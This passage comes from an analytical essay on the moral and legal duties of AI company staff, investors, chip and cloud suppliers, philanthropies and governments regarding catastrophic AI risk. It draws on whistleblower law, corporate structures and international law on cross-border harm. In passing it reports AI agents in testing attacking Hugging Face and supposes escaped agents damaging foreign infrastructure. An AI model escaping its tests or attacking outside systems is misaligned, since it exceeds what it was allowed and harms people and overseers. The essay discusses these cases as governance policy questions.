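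That answers much but not all of the 2024 complaint. The special protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably leaves out the engineer who made training 1% cheaper. It covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and suitable people inside the company, but not to journalists. A general worry that the industry is moving too fast would also be hard to fit under the words "specific and substantial danger".

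In the European Union, the whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It can also protect people who go public, for example when official channels have failed. But the report has to concern a breach. The Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so many serious dangers would probably involve a breach. An employee who thinks her company has followed every rule but is about to do something terrible has much weaker protection.

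American securities law also protects people who report suspected violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI must disclose their risks to investors before they go public. An employee who believes that a prospectus hides a known danger could therefore report it with some protection. But a company that plainly discloses a danger to investors, even a lethal one, has met its duty to disclose it.

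### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, days after news of the Hugging Face attack, employees of several AI companies published a much larger appeal, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development deliberately. They wrote that competition prevented any company or country from slowing down alone.

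The statement had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Its website listed 1,171 a day later, and Deseret News counted 1,376 the following week, at least a quarter of them anonymous. The signatories included Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

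In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz quotes a count of signatures by company from the first evening, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. Few if any signatures came from SpaceX.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. OpenAI said the world might at some point need to pace AI, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the American government. It is a little odd that so many people signed anonymously when two of the main employers supported the statement. Some probably worked elsewhere or wanted privacy, but others may have doubted that the support would last.

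The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, although Deseret News reported that they did. Mowshowitz thinks the careful wording was right because it let people sign without agreeing on how bad the danger was. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, found the wording too soft. He compared the opening sentence to engineers promising "dramatically better commutes" from a bridge they thought might collapse.

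### One resignation and two replies

Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic on 7 September, after three years of research on training models there and, before that, at OpenAI. Nolan quotes him as saying that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood it well but were racing because they trusted no rival to be as careful. He urged other researchers to consider whether to keep their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions".

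Two of his colleagues largely agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said in a personal capacity that the most senior employees were the most worried. He said researchers had no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that "nudge" them towards better behaviour.

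Coxon, Hubinger and Marks seem to disagree less about the danger than about what staying can achieve. Coxon's departure drew attention, but a company can easily dismiss a former employee's complaints as a grudge. Hubinger and Marks made his harder to dismiss, and their word counted partly because they still worked there. Staying is reasonable for them if their teams' findings can delay or change a model. If they came to think the findings could not, their own estimates of the danger would be a strong reason to leave.

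### Whether asking the government is enough

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, replied to the July statement, "It is their company. They could just stop." That is unfair to most of the signatories, who had no power to halt a company. It is a better objection to Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki, though they could reasonably answer that stopping one company might achieve little.

If Hindriks is right that people who can't prevent a harm alone must join forces, signing was a good start. Ludwig calls pressing for effective government policy a "primary and minimal duty", and has in mind citizens who can do little about climate change except vote. AI researchers can do more, so their duty is harder to fulfill. The signatories asked a government to support the development of tools that somebody might later use. Even if the government had agreed at once, no model would have immediately become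 safer, and each signatory would still have had to decide what to do about her own work.

The signatories also said that some of the missing tools were technical, and they are among the people best able to build them. When he signed, John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he wanted companies to "start designing these mechanisms voluntarily", before the government got involved. For example, engineers could work out how an outsider might check what a data centre is training. A chief scientist who signed could assign a team to that now, and has a duty to do so or explain why not.

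A signatory without the authority to assign a team can still ask what her employer's endorsement meant in practice. OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August, a month after it backed the statement, it had begun training a model much more powerful than any it had released. The OpenAI employees who had signed, about 350 by the first evening, could have jointly asked their managers in writing what test result would make the company stop that training run. Asking would have put very few of their jobs at risk, and a refusal to answer would have helped them decide whether to stay.

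## What funders owe

The model that OpenAI began training on 28 August needed money and computers as well as engineers. The people who provide the money and computers rarely design or test a model, but they can attach conditions to their support or withdraw it. How much responsibility they bear depends on what they gain and what they control.

| Funder | What it gains | What it controls | Main basis of its duty | What it should do |
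|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity investors | A share of the profits | New money, and sometimes votes or a board seat | Benefit, plus contribution if the company receives their money | Set conditions on new money, use any votes, and put some of their gains into independent testing |
| Cloud and chip suppliers | Sales, and often shares as well | Computing power that is hard to replace | Contribution and capacity | Put safety terms in contracts and refuse customers who break them |
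| Philanthropies | No profit, though their donors may own AI shares | Grants | Capacity | Pay for testing and research without controlling the results |
| Public research agencies | No profit | Grants and the rules that come with them | Capacity | Pay for work that companies neglect, and refuse to fund dangerous experiments |

An investor contributes to the risk only if the company gets the money. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, offers both new shares and some that existing owners are selling. Anthropic will receive money only for the new ones. After the listing, someone who buys Anthropic shares on the stock exchange will usually be paying the previous owner. She will have contributed almost nothing to training a model, but she will profit if the models sell, so the benefit principle is the better reason to ask something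 of her.

### Money for building and money for checking

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, much of it on AI data centres, according to Fortune's figures from October. Anthropic has also committed to $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, according to Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the company's total computing commitments at $750 billion.

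Philanthropic spending on safety is growing quickly from a much lower base. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the organisation, probably the largest philanthropic funder in the field, committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone and expects to pass $1 billion for the year. Even $1 billion is only about $1 for every $740 the four technology companies planned to invest. The comparison leaves out safety research inside AI companies, which outsiders can't measure well.

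Philanthropies also lack staff. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post by people at Coefficient Giving, describes critical gaps that nobody has sent in a good application to fill. To fill them, grantmakers have to find people and persuade them to start something, which takes far more staff time per dollar than choosing among applicants. A philanthropy with plenty of money may therefore have a duty to hire more grantmakers before it makes more grants.

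The frontier companies' joint effort is tiny by comparison. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes a fund of just over $10 million, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies have supported since October 2023. At the planned rate, the four big technology companies spend that much about every seven minutes. The fund's second and latest round of grants, in December 2025, gave more than $5 million to 11 of over 100 proposals, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, and the fund's remaining money will go to narrow research projects.

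The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* limited the round to research on models that companies had already deployed. Researchers could not have used the grants to study agents like the ones OpenAI was still testing when they attacked Hugging Face. If the four technology companies gave 0.1% of their planned capital spending to independent testing, it would receive $740 million a year, more than 70 times the fund's original $10 million.

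### What suppliers can put in a contract

When one investor turns a developer down, others can often replace the money within weeks. Computing power at the largest scale is harder to replace, because few companies make the chips or run big enough data centres. The experts in the Delphi survey gave infrastructure providers comparatively little responsibility, which seems too little for any supplier a frontier company could not train its models without.

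A cloud supplier could refuse to host the largest training runs unless an independent evaluator has access to them. It could also require customers to report serious incidents quickly, and reserve the right to suspend service after one. An evaluator whom both companies accept, rather than the supplier, should decide whether a customer has broken these terms. Google, for example, sells computing power to Anthropic and also competes with it, so it would have a commercial interest in finding a breach.

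Suppliers could also make pausing cheaper. Mills reports that some of Anthropic's agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, and that missing certain obligations could trigger defaults on others. Suppose Alder pays $1 billion a month for computing that it can use only for training. A six-month pause would waste $6 billion. If the contract let the supplier resell that computing during a safety pause, and resale recovered 80% of the price, Alder would lose $1.2 billion. Such a clause would be a small concession while chips are scarce, and suppliers could offer it without waiting for a law.

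### Who controls Anthropic and OpenAI

Ordinary shareholders usually influence a company by electing its directors. Under Anthropic's October filing, its Long-Term Benefit Trust will elect a majority of the board. The seven founders will jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, including the election of the other directors. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. Their votes could matter if no majority of the founders agreed, because the founders' share would then be split in the same proportions as the public's votes.

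Some earlier investors had more say. Before the listing, holders of voting preferred shares elected one of the seven directors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

| | Anthropic, under the October filing | OpenAI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The trust elects a majority, and the founders' share decides the rest | The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, appoints all of them |
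| Suppliers that own shares | Amazon and Google, without votes | Microsoft, with about 27% in October 2025 |
| Company's legal form | Public benefit corporation | Public benefit corporation |
| Main weakness as a check | Founders and employees together can overrule the trust | Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board |

Anthropic's structure protects its directors from shareholders who want faster releases. As a public benefit corporation, the company must also balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the shares less because of this.

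But shareholders who want more caution have no more power than those who want less. The cautious ones must rely on the trust, whose four current trustees are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety, and points out that the founders and employees can overrule it.

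The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, has more formal power over OpenAI than any outside investor. It can replace the company's directors at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Aguilar and Bracy (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that this power comes from a special share, so the Foundation could sell its whole 26% stake and keep control. The Foundation can also halt the release of a model, according to Not For Private Gain's *November update*.

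However, most of the people who would use this power also run the company it is meant to restrain. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the restructuring, reports that only two of the Foundation's 11 directors do not also sit on the company's board. One of them is the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September and also advises the American government's AI testing centre. He will stay out of all model evaluations there to avoid a conflict of interest, according to the OpenAI Foundation, so the government has lost an experienced tester.

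*OpenAI Report Card* also describes a $20 billion contract between OpenAI and Cerebras, a chip company in which Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo had personal stakes. Slower training could reduce OpenAI's business with a company its own leaders have invested in.

The Foundation also has a financial conflict. Its interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If delaying a model cut that value by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $1.7 billion on paper. That is more than the $1 billion in grants that IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports it had approved over eight months, but the Foundation would still have about $165 billion. Few funders can stop a dangerous release, and fewer could afford to do so as easily, so the capacity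 principle gives the Foundation a stronger duty to use its veto than to make any particular grant.

### Investors who cannot vote

An investor without a vote has the most influence before buying. Large funds could make taking part in the offering conditional on Anthropic guaranteeing its embedded evaluators a fixed term of access. Once they own shares, they can still criticise the company publicly, and they should at least not press it to cut corners on safety. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors of unclear returns on its safety spending. Shareholders who buy after that warning have little ground to complain about the safety budget.

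Refusing to invest in a company as rich as Anthropic is largely pointless, because other investors can replace the capital. Mowshowitz calculates that it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, so a fund that stayed out of the listing would not stop any training run soon. The economists Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen studied investors who avoid companies on ethical grounds, and found that this changed the companies' cost of capital too little to affect what they did. They recommended buying shares and using the votes, which Anthropic's structure prevents. Refusal probably matters more at a young company with few willing backers, where an investor can also negotiate for a board seat. Even where refusing achieves nothing, an investor who profits can put part of the gain into independent testing.

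Investors can't claim that nobody warned them, an excuse that would have reduced what they owed. Ortutay counts 93 pages of risk factors in a 335-page filing (*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, 2026). Nolan highlights a warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe (*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Disclosure like this also makes it harder for a company to tell investors one thing and the public another.

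But a prospectus covers harm to shareholders. Anthropic warns that inadequate safety measures could lead to accidents, regulation or "reputational harm", and so hurt its business. Deaths matter there only if they affect the shares. Suppose a shareholder has $10,000 in Alder, and a risky release has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that makes the shares worthless and a 99% chance of raising their value by 5%. On average she gains $395, so even with perfect disclosure she has a financial reason to favour the release.

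Even if the law requires a fund manager to put clients' returns first, that duty can be a reason for caution when her portfolio is broad. Suppose a $100 billion pension fund has $2 billion in Alder, and the same catastrophe would also wipe 20% off its other investments. The release would lose the fund about $117 million on average. It would be profitable only if the catastrophe took less than about 8% off those other investments. A manager who cares only about her clients' money should therefore oppose the release if she thinks a catastrophe would do serious economic damage. A specialised technology fund would have less to lose elsewhere, so its manager may need to ask clients whether they would accept a lower return.

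### The pause on gain-of-function research

Public agencies have tried withholding money from a whole line of research. In October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for gain-of-function experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading among them through the air. It asked scientists already doing such work to stop voluntarily, whoever was paying them. The pause halted 21 projects, though the National Institutes of Health later made exceptions for ten of them.

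During the pause, officials commissioned a study of the risks and benefits and took advice from a biosecurity board. In December 2017 they replaced the pause with a system that required a panel at the federal health department to review the most dangerous proposals before the department funded them.

The pause did not cover laboratories funded privately or from abroad, and it left out other dangerous viruses. It was also hard to tell which experiments it covered. In 2016 NIH officials questioned whether American-funded experiments on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan fell under the pause, and decided they did not. The review system depended on similar judgements, because the agency funding the research chose which proposals to send to the panel, and sent only a handful. Officials wrote a broader policy in 2024. A year later a new executive order again suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function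 research and required officials to replace that policy.

A funder can stop work that depends on its money and use the pause to prepare better rules. A similar pause by research agencies would barely affect frontier AI companies, but one by computing suppliers could affect them more. The suppliers would first need a workable definition of the training they meant to stop and someone independent to decide on exceptions. The NIH example suggests that both are difficult.

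### Donors with AI shares

Public agencies may be more useful as a buffer between AI money and the people who receive it. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which has announced its first 60 grantees. The project has £27 million from governments, philanthropies and companies, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Business Today (2026) reports that OpenAI's contribution goes through the Institute's existing grantmaking process, so OpenAI helps pay for the research without running the selection of grantees.

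The AI Safety Fund has moved in the opposite direction. Meridian, an outside organisation, ran the fund until it closed down in 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum then took over. The fund's grantees include Apollo Research and SecureBio, which also assess models for OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies belong to the Forum, which therefore pays some of its members' evaluators. The grants are small, but a larger fund should not work this way.

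Philanthropists can have the same conflict. Jaan Tallinn, who supports the AI Safety Fund, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Evidence from medicine suggests that such ties matter even when nobody cheats. A 2017 Cochrane review found that drug and device studies funded by manufacturers were about 27% more likely to report favourable results than other studies. Nobody has enough cases yet to tell whether AI evaluators are more or less biased than that.

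The conflict could soon involve much more money. Lichtenberg reports that each of Anthropic's founders owns about 240 million shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. Anthropic has also put about 5% of the company into its Public Benefit Fund. At the valuation of almost $2 trillion that Nolan reported in September, the fund would hold about $100 billion, and the founders' gifts would be worth roughly $160 billion. An evaluator who delayed an Anthropic model could then reduce the wealth of the field's biggest donors.

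Refusing all this money would leave evaluators more dependent on fees from the companies they assess. Separating the donors from the decisions would be better. Donors could give money years in advance, without the power to take it back, to a body whose trustees own no AI shares. That body would choose the evaluators and publish its reasons. Anthropic's founders could agree to terms like these now, before evaluators come to depend on their gifts. Some grants also carry less risk of bias. Founders Pledge, for example, supports a dashboard where anyone can compare test results, using a format that the American government's testing centre has adopted.

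## What national governments owe

Funders and suppliers can refuse to deal with a reckless company, but only a government can order it to stop and hold its domestic rivals to the same rule. A government can do this without an international body, as the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed.

Many governments, though, want powerful AI for their own armies and economies, and a government trying to get it before its rivals is a poor judge of how fast to develop it. People in other countries share the danger but can't vote that government out. International law already gives those people some protection, which lawyers developed mostly in disputes over smoke, rivers and ships.

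### A smelter in British Columbia

In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a Canadian company's smelter at Trail, a few miles north of the border, damaged crops and trees in Washington State. The two governments agreed in 1935 to let an American, a Canadian and a Belgian arbitrate, as the United Nations' *Trail Smelter Case* (1941) records. In 1938 the arbitrators ordered Canada to pay $78,000 for damage done between 1932 and 1937, according to InforMEA, a database of environmental law.

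The Trail Smelter tribunal addressed future harm in its 1941 decision. According to the UN Environment Programme, it held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, to cause injury by fumes in another state, if the injury is serious and shown by "clear and convincing evidence". The tribunal also limited the smelter's emissions and required continued measurement of them.

The Trail smelter was privately owned, but the arbitrators still made Canada responsible for ensuring that it complied with international law. By the same reasoning, if an American company's AI agent attacked a hospital in Peru, the American government could not treat the attack as solely the company's responsibility.

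The precedent has limits. Canada had agreed to arbitrate, and everyone knew where the fumes came from. An escaped AI agent might work through rented computers in a dozen countries, and the United States could refuse to arbitrate. The precedent also requires clear and convincing evidence of injury, which would come too late if the injury were a catastrophe.

### The articles of 2001

The International Law Commission (2001), a body of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, extended the principle to hazardous activities in general. Its articles on prevention cover private activities as well as public ones. Governments have not turned the articles into a treaty (United Nations, *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*), so they matter mainly as evidence of customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they consider themselves bound.

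The Commission defines risk by combining the probability of harm with its size, so a small chance of disaster counts as well as a large chance of lesser harm. A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people abroad this year would carry 100 expected deaths, the same as a factory with an even chance of killing 200, and both would easily meet the definition.

| Duty of the host state under the articles | Possible equivalent for frontier AI |
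|---|---|
| Authorise the activity in advance, and any major change to it | License large training runs, and license a model again before it gets risky new powers |
| Assess possible harm abroad | Test whether the model could attack foreign networks or help make a pathogen |
| Notify the states at risk and wait up to six months for a reply | Send other governments the test results before deciding |
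| Consult them in good faith | Discuss safeguards before release |
| Monitor the activity and end permission if necessary | Put inspectors in the company and be ready to stop training |

The states at risk have no veto. If the talks fail, the host state may go ahead as long as it takes their interests into account. It may also withhold information that is vital to its national security or to protecting industrial secrets. For frontier AI, that could include most of what other governments need to know.

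The notification rule also fits AI awkwardly because a smelter threatens one or two neighbours, while a frontier model might threaten every country, and six months is a long time in this industry. Governments would probably need a shared office to receive the results and respond quickly. The American pre-release framework, which is secret, falls far short of this.

### Whether the harm is physical

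The articles apply only to harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The Commission wanted to exclude harm from monetary and economic policies, and explained that the harm must follow from the activity's physical nature, "not from an intervening policy decision". The articles therefore cover the risk that a weapons stockpile explodes by accident, but not the risk that an army uses it.

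An AI system that escaped from a test and shut down a foreign power grid would be much like the exploding stockpile. Nobody would have decided to attack the grid, but patients on ventilators would die just as they would if a bomb had cut the power. Software has no explosive properties, and the Commission was probably thinking of smoke and chemicals. But its notes also cite a 1927 treaty that forbids radio stations to interfere with other countries' signals, so it had given at least some thought to harm that travels as a signal.

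Misuse is harder to fit under the articles because, if a terrorist used an American model to design a virus, the terrorist's decision would come between the training and the deaths. An older rule may help. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn ships about mines in its waters, which had killed more than forty British sailors. The Court didn't establish who had laid the mines. It held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states.

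That rule covers deliberate attacks and has no physical limit, but it depends on what the government knows. Taken alone, it would reward a government for never testing its companies' models.

### What a government should have foreseen

The International Law Commission's test is what a properly informed observer would have known. A government must keep looking for dangerous activities and can't excuse itself by saying it underestimated them, but it isn't responsible for consequences that nobody could have foreseen.

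A government's responsibility depends largely on how precisely it must be able to foresee the harm. If a general warning that AI might be dangerous is enough, almost any AI disaster was foreseeable, but almost none was if officials must predict the exact route. It seems reasonable to require that they could foresee the kind of harm, just as a safety inspector at a chemical plant needn't know which valve will fail. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, no host government can call an escape from testing unforeseeable.

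The Commission also gives the example of a safe reservoir that becomes dangerous after an earthquake. The duty of prevention then applies to its operation. An AI model can likewise become dangerous if someone discovers how to remove its safeguards. The owner of a reservoir can drain it, but a company can't recall weights it has published. Before a developer publishes a model's weights, the host government therefore has to consider what people might later do with the model.

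### How much care is enough

The duty to prevent harm requires a state to exercise due diligence in controlling hazardous activities. A state can meet this standard of care and still fail to prevent an accident. The Commission expects the care of "a good Government", and more care where the hazard is greater or the state is richer and better organised. The United States and China would therefore have to meet a high standard.

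During the American Civil War, the Confederacy raided Union merchant ships with the *Alabama*, which a British shipyard had built. Britain later argued that it owed only the care governments ordinarily take in domestic matters. The arbitrators objected that Britain had overlooked its duty to amend its laws if they were too weak. Likewise, an American official may be right that no agency has the legal power to license AI models, but that would be a poor defence against another country's complaint.

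In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on climate change. Such opinions don't bind states, but they carry great weight. Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* explains that the Court considered states to owe the whole international community a duty to prevent significant cross-border harm. If the same holds for AI, a country could complain about another's recklessness without first being harmed itself.

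The United Nations text of the opinion lists the level of scientific knowledge, the risk of harm and the urgency among the factors that determine how much care a state must take. In discussing the Paris Agreement, the Court called the standard for cutting emissions "stringent". Governments must make their best efforts, which may include passing laws, enforcing them and monitoring private companies, but they need not guarantee success.

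The possible harm from AI is enormous and the technology is moving fast, and both factors call for more care. But the Court also relied on climate scientists' very high confidence that the risks grow with every increment of warming, and AI scientists agree far less about catastrophe. The case for a strict duty to investigate is therefore stronger than the case for a duty to ban, since a government that can't yet tell whether a model is dangerous has more reason to pay for tests.

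The Court also rejected some high-emitting countries' argument that the climate treaties take precedence in defining what states owe, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025). By analogy, if governments agreed a weak Manchester Compact on AI, signing it wouldn't necessarily fulfil their wider duty.

### The argument that states must already regulate

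Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because of the risk of human extinction. Their argument has three main steps:

1. Under the precautionary principle, states may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This principle now reaches beyond the environment to health and dangerous technologies.
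2. Precaution is part of due diligence, so it can require action as well as permit it. An international tribunal applied it in 2011 to seabed mining where there were "plausible indications of potential risks".
3. The human right to life requires states to protect people from foreseeable threats, including threats from private companies and threats that cross borders.

Governments' duty to regulate companies matters because human rights law mostly doesn't bind companies directly. Human rights law also gives people somewhere to bring a case. In a complaint against Australia, the UN's Human Rights Committee considered threats to life from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead, so the danger need not be imminent. The European Court of Human Rights has required governments to license and supervise dangerous activities such as waste sites.

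Lawyers dispute the first two steps. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that some scholars confine the precautionary principle to the environment, and others think it justifies regulation but does not require it. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised the principle as general international law. Courts have used it more since then, but mostly in cases about pollution and health.

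Critics also object that precaution sacrifices AI's benefits. McGinnis considers those benefits certain and the danger speculative, and thinks governments should wait until regulators know more. Waiting can be sensible if regulators learn enough before harm occurs and mistakes are reversible, but neither is a safe assumption for a model that could escape or whose weights are public. Druzin and colleagues reply by citing Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of the precautionary principle who accepts it for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability. Sunstein would still have regulators choose the cheapest effective measure, so his position supports cheap inspections more clearly than an expensive ban.

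One proposal is that companies should have to show that they fully understand a model's possible harms before selling it. In a 2010 case about pulp mills, the International Court of Justice said that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof. The International Law Commission asks for less than the proposal does, placing the heavier burden on the host state only when the question is whether that state did its duty. This is fair, because outsiders can't inspect the models or see the government's files. A host state that keeps its testing rules secret would struggle to prove its diligence.

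The human rights approach also works worst in the countries where the leading developers are based. China has signed but never ratified the main treaty on civil and political rights, and the United States has long denied that the treaty applies outside its territory. Druzin and colleagues answer that the right to life binds all states as customary law, but a victim abroad would still struggle to find a court that could order either government to act. Their argument is persuasive for a duty to investigate and supervise frontier AI, but less so for a duty to stop every model that nobody can prove safe.

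### What space law does differently

Space law doesn't rely on due diligence in the same way. During negotiations in the 1960s, the Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for governments, and the United States wanted to allow companies to operate there too. They compromised in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which allows companies to operate in space but makes each state internationally responsible for its companies' activities, as it is for its own, and requires it to authorise and continually supervise them.

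Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a launching state must also pay for damage its space object causes on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, even if it took every reasonable precaution. For damage in space, the victim must prove that the state was at fault. "Launching state" includes the state that launches the object, the one that orders the launch and the one whose territory or facility is used, so several states can be liable for the same crash.

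In 1978 a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite, Cosmos 954, scattered radioactive debris across northern Canada. Canada didn't have to prove that Soviet engineers had been careless, but it still had to negotiate compensation. It claimed about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union agreed in 1981 to pay C$3 million.

A similar rule for AI would make a government answerable for a company's conduct even if its officials had been diligent. Suppose a government estimates a 1% chance this year that a model from one of its companies will do $200 billion of damage abroad. Its expected bill would be $2 billion, so it could justify spending up to $1 billion on inspections that halved the risk. It would probably also require the companies to carry insurance, as several governments do for rocket launches.

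Liability for AI would be harder to assign. A satellite has a known owner and launch site, but a company in California might train a model in Norway that a programmer in Brazil then alters. The simplest rule would hold liable both the state where the developer is based and the state where the training took place. Even then, a victim would have to prove which model did the damage, and no government could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions. The duty to authorise and supervise would therefore do more good than liability.

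### Hosts, suppliers and everyone else

States differ in how much they contribute to the danger and in what they can do about it. Page (2011), in *Climatic Justice and the Fair Distribution of Atmospheric Burdens*, shows why wealth alone is a poor way to divide duties among them. Australia was a little richer per person than Germany, so a rule based on wealth would have put a larger share of the climate burden on each Australian than on each German, even though Germany had emitted about 890 tonnes of carbon dioxide per citizen since 1900 and Australia about 580. For AI, the same rule would put a larger burden on each Swiss citizen than on each American, although the United States hosts most of the leading developers.

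| Place | Position | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Host of many frontier companies and of the main chip designers | License and supervise developers, share findings about risk, negotiate with China |
| China | Host of the main rival developers | The same, and make clear when its developers would have to stop |
| United Kingdom | Home of Google DeepMind's headquarters and a leading public testing body | Regulate the work done in London and test models for countries that can't |
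| European Union | Large market with binding rules; a Dutch firm makes machines essential for advanced chips | Hire enough staff to use its powers, and attach safety terms to exports |
| Vanuatu | Exposed, with no frontier developer or important supplier | Protect its own services and press the others to act |

Google DeepMind is based in Britain, though an American company owns it. Under the Commission's articles, a state is responsible for hazardous activities on its territory, and where two states have jurisdiction over the same activity, each has its own duties. Britain therefore has some of a host's duties as well as a tester's, and it can't wait for an international compact before meeting them.

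Supplier states contribute less directly. Advanced chips depend on American designs, Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines, so a few governments could slow developers far beyond their borders. In its climate opinion, the Court cited its 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia, which held that the care a state owes depends partly on its capacity to influence events. The 2007 judgment found that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the Srebrenica massacre, even though Serbia hadn't directed it. That duty came from the Genocide Convention and doesn't automatically apply to chips. But the moral point still applies, and a supplier that could easily stop a dangerous project bears some responsibility for whether it goes ahead.

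Governments can also misuse their power over chip exports. If the United States denies chips to China while its own companies race, it may reduce the number of competitors, but it does not make the American companies any safer. Export controls are more credible as a safety measure when domestic buyers have to meet the same safety terms as foreign ones.

Vanuatu, a Pacific state of roughly 330,000 people, has no such power. A cyberattack in November 2022 disabled its government's computer systems for weeks, and officials went back to pen and paper. The government owes its citizens backups and emergency plans, but it can't fairly be expected to defend itself alone against the strongest models. The states that create the danger should help pay for its defense.

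A small state can influence the law. Vanuatu led the campaign that persuaded the UN General Assembly in March 2023 to ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on climate change. A similar campaign could persuade the Assembly to ask the Court whether the duty of prevention covers AI, and no country that hosts a frontier AI company could veto the request. The climate opinion took more than two years, however, so exposed states should also press for immediate notice of AI incidents.

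### When a rival won't stop

American and Chinese officials can each argue that restraint would give the other country the lead. This argument deserves to be taken seriously because a government has to protect its citizens, and a hostile state with much stronger AI might threaten them. If the United States stopped all training and China didn't, Americans could be in more danger.

This doesn't relieve either government of its duties to Vanuatu, which isn't in the race. The Commission's articles contain no exception for dangerous activities that a rival also pursues. They do allow states to weigh an activity's importance to the host against the possible harm to others, and national security could count in that balance. National security is a reason to take some risks, but it doesn't excuse a government from measuring them. A country can license developers and report escapes without losing its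 lead, and securing models against theft helps preserve that lead.

A country with a lead, like a company with one, can use some of its lead time for safety checks and still be ahead. China's progress is a reason to keep those delays shorter than the lead. A government that never uses any of its lead this way has little basis for claiming that it wants the lead for the sake of safety.

A rival's progress arguably also strengthens the duty to negotiate. As China catches up, Washington can control less of the danger alone, and each side gains more from limits that bind both. In its climate opinion, the Court recognised a customary duty to cooperate on protecting the environment. In an earlier case about the North Sea, it said that negotiations are not meaningful if one side insists on its position without considering any change. The American and Chinese presidents have discussed AI, but a meeting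 that produces no terms is weak evidence of good faith.

The two arguments conflict mainly over who should make the first concession. An American pause could make an agreement less likely if China saw it as weakness, or more likely if China saw it as proof that Washington was serious. Nobody knows how China would react, and the answer may change with the people in power. As with companies, a conditional offer to pause, with published terms, would be safer than either racing or stopping alone. The Outer Space Treaty shows that rivals can agree on rules for a dangerous technology while competing fiercely in it.

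### Who pays inside each country

When a state fulfils a duty, its citizens bear the cost through taxes, higher prices or delayed benefits. Collins, in *Distributing States' Duties*, argues that the reason for the duty should determine how citizens share that cost. If the state has the duty because of harm, the people who helped cause the harm should pay, and if it has the duty because it is able to help, people should pay according to their own ability.

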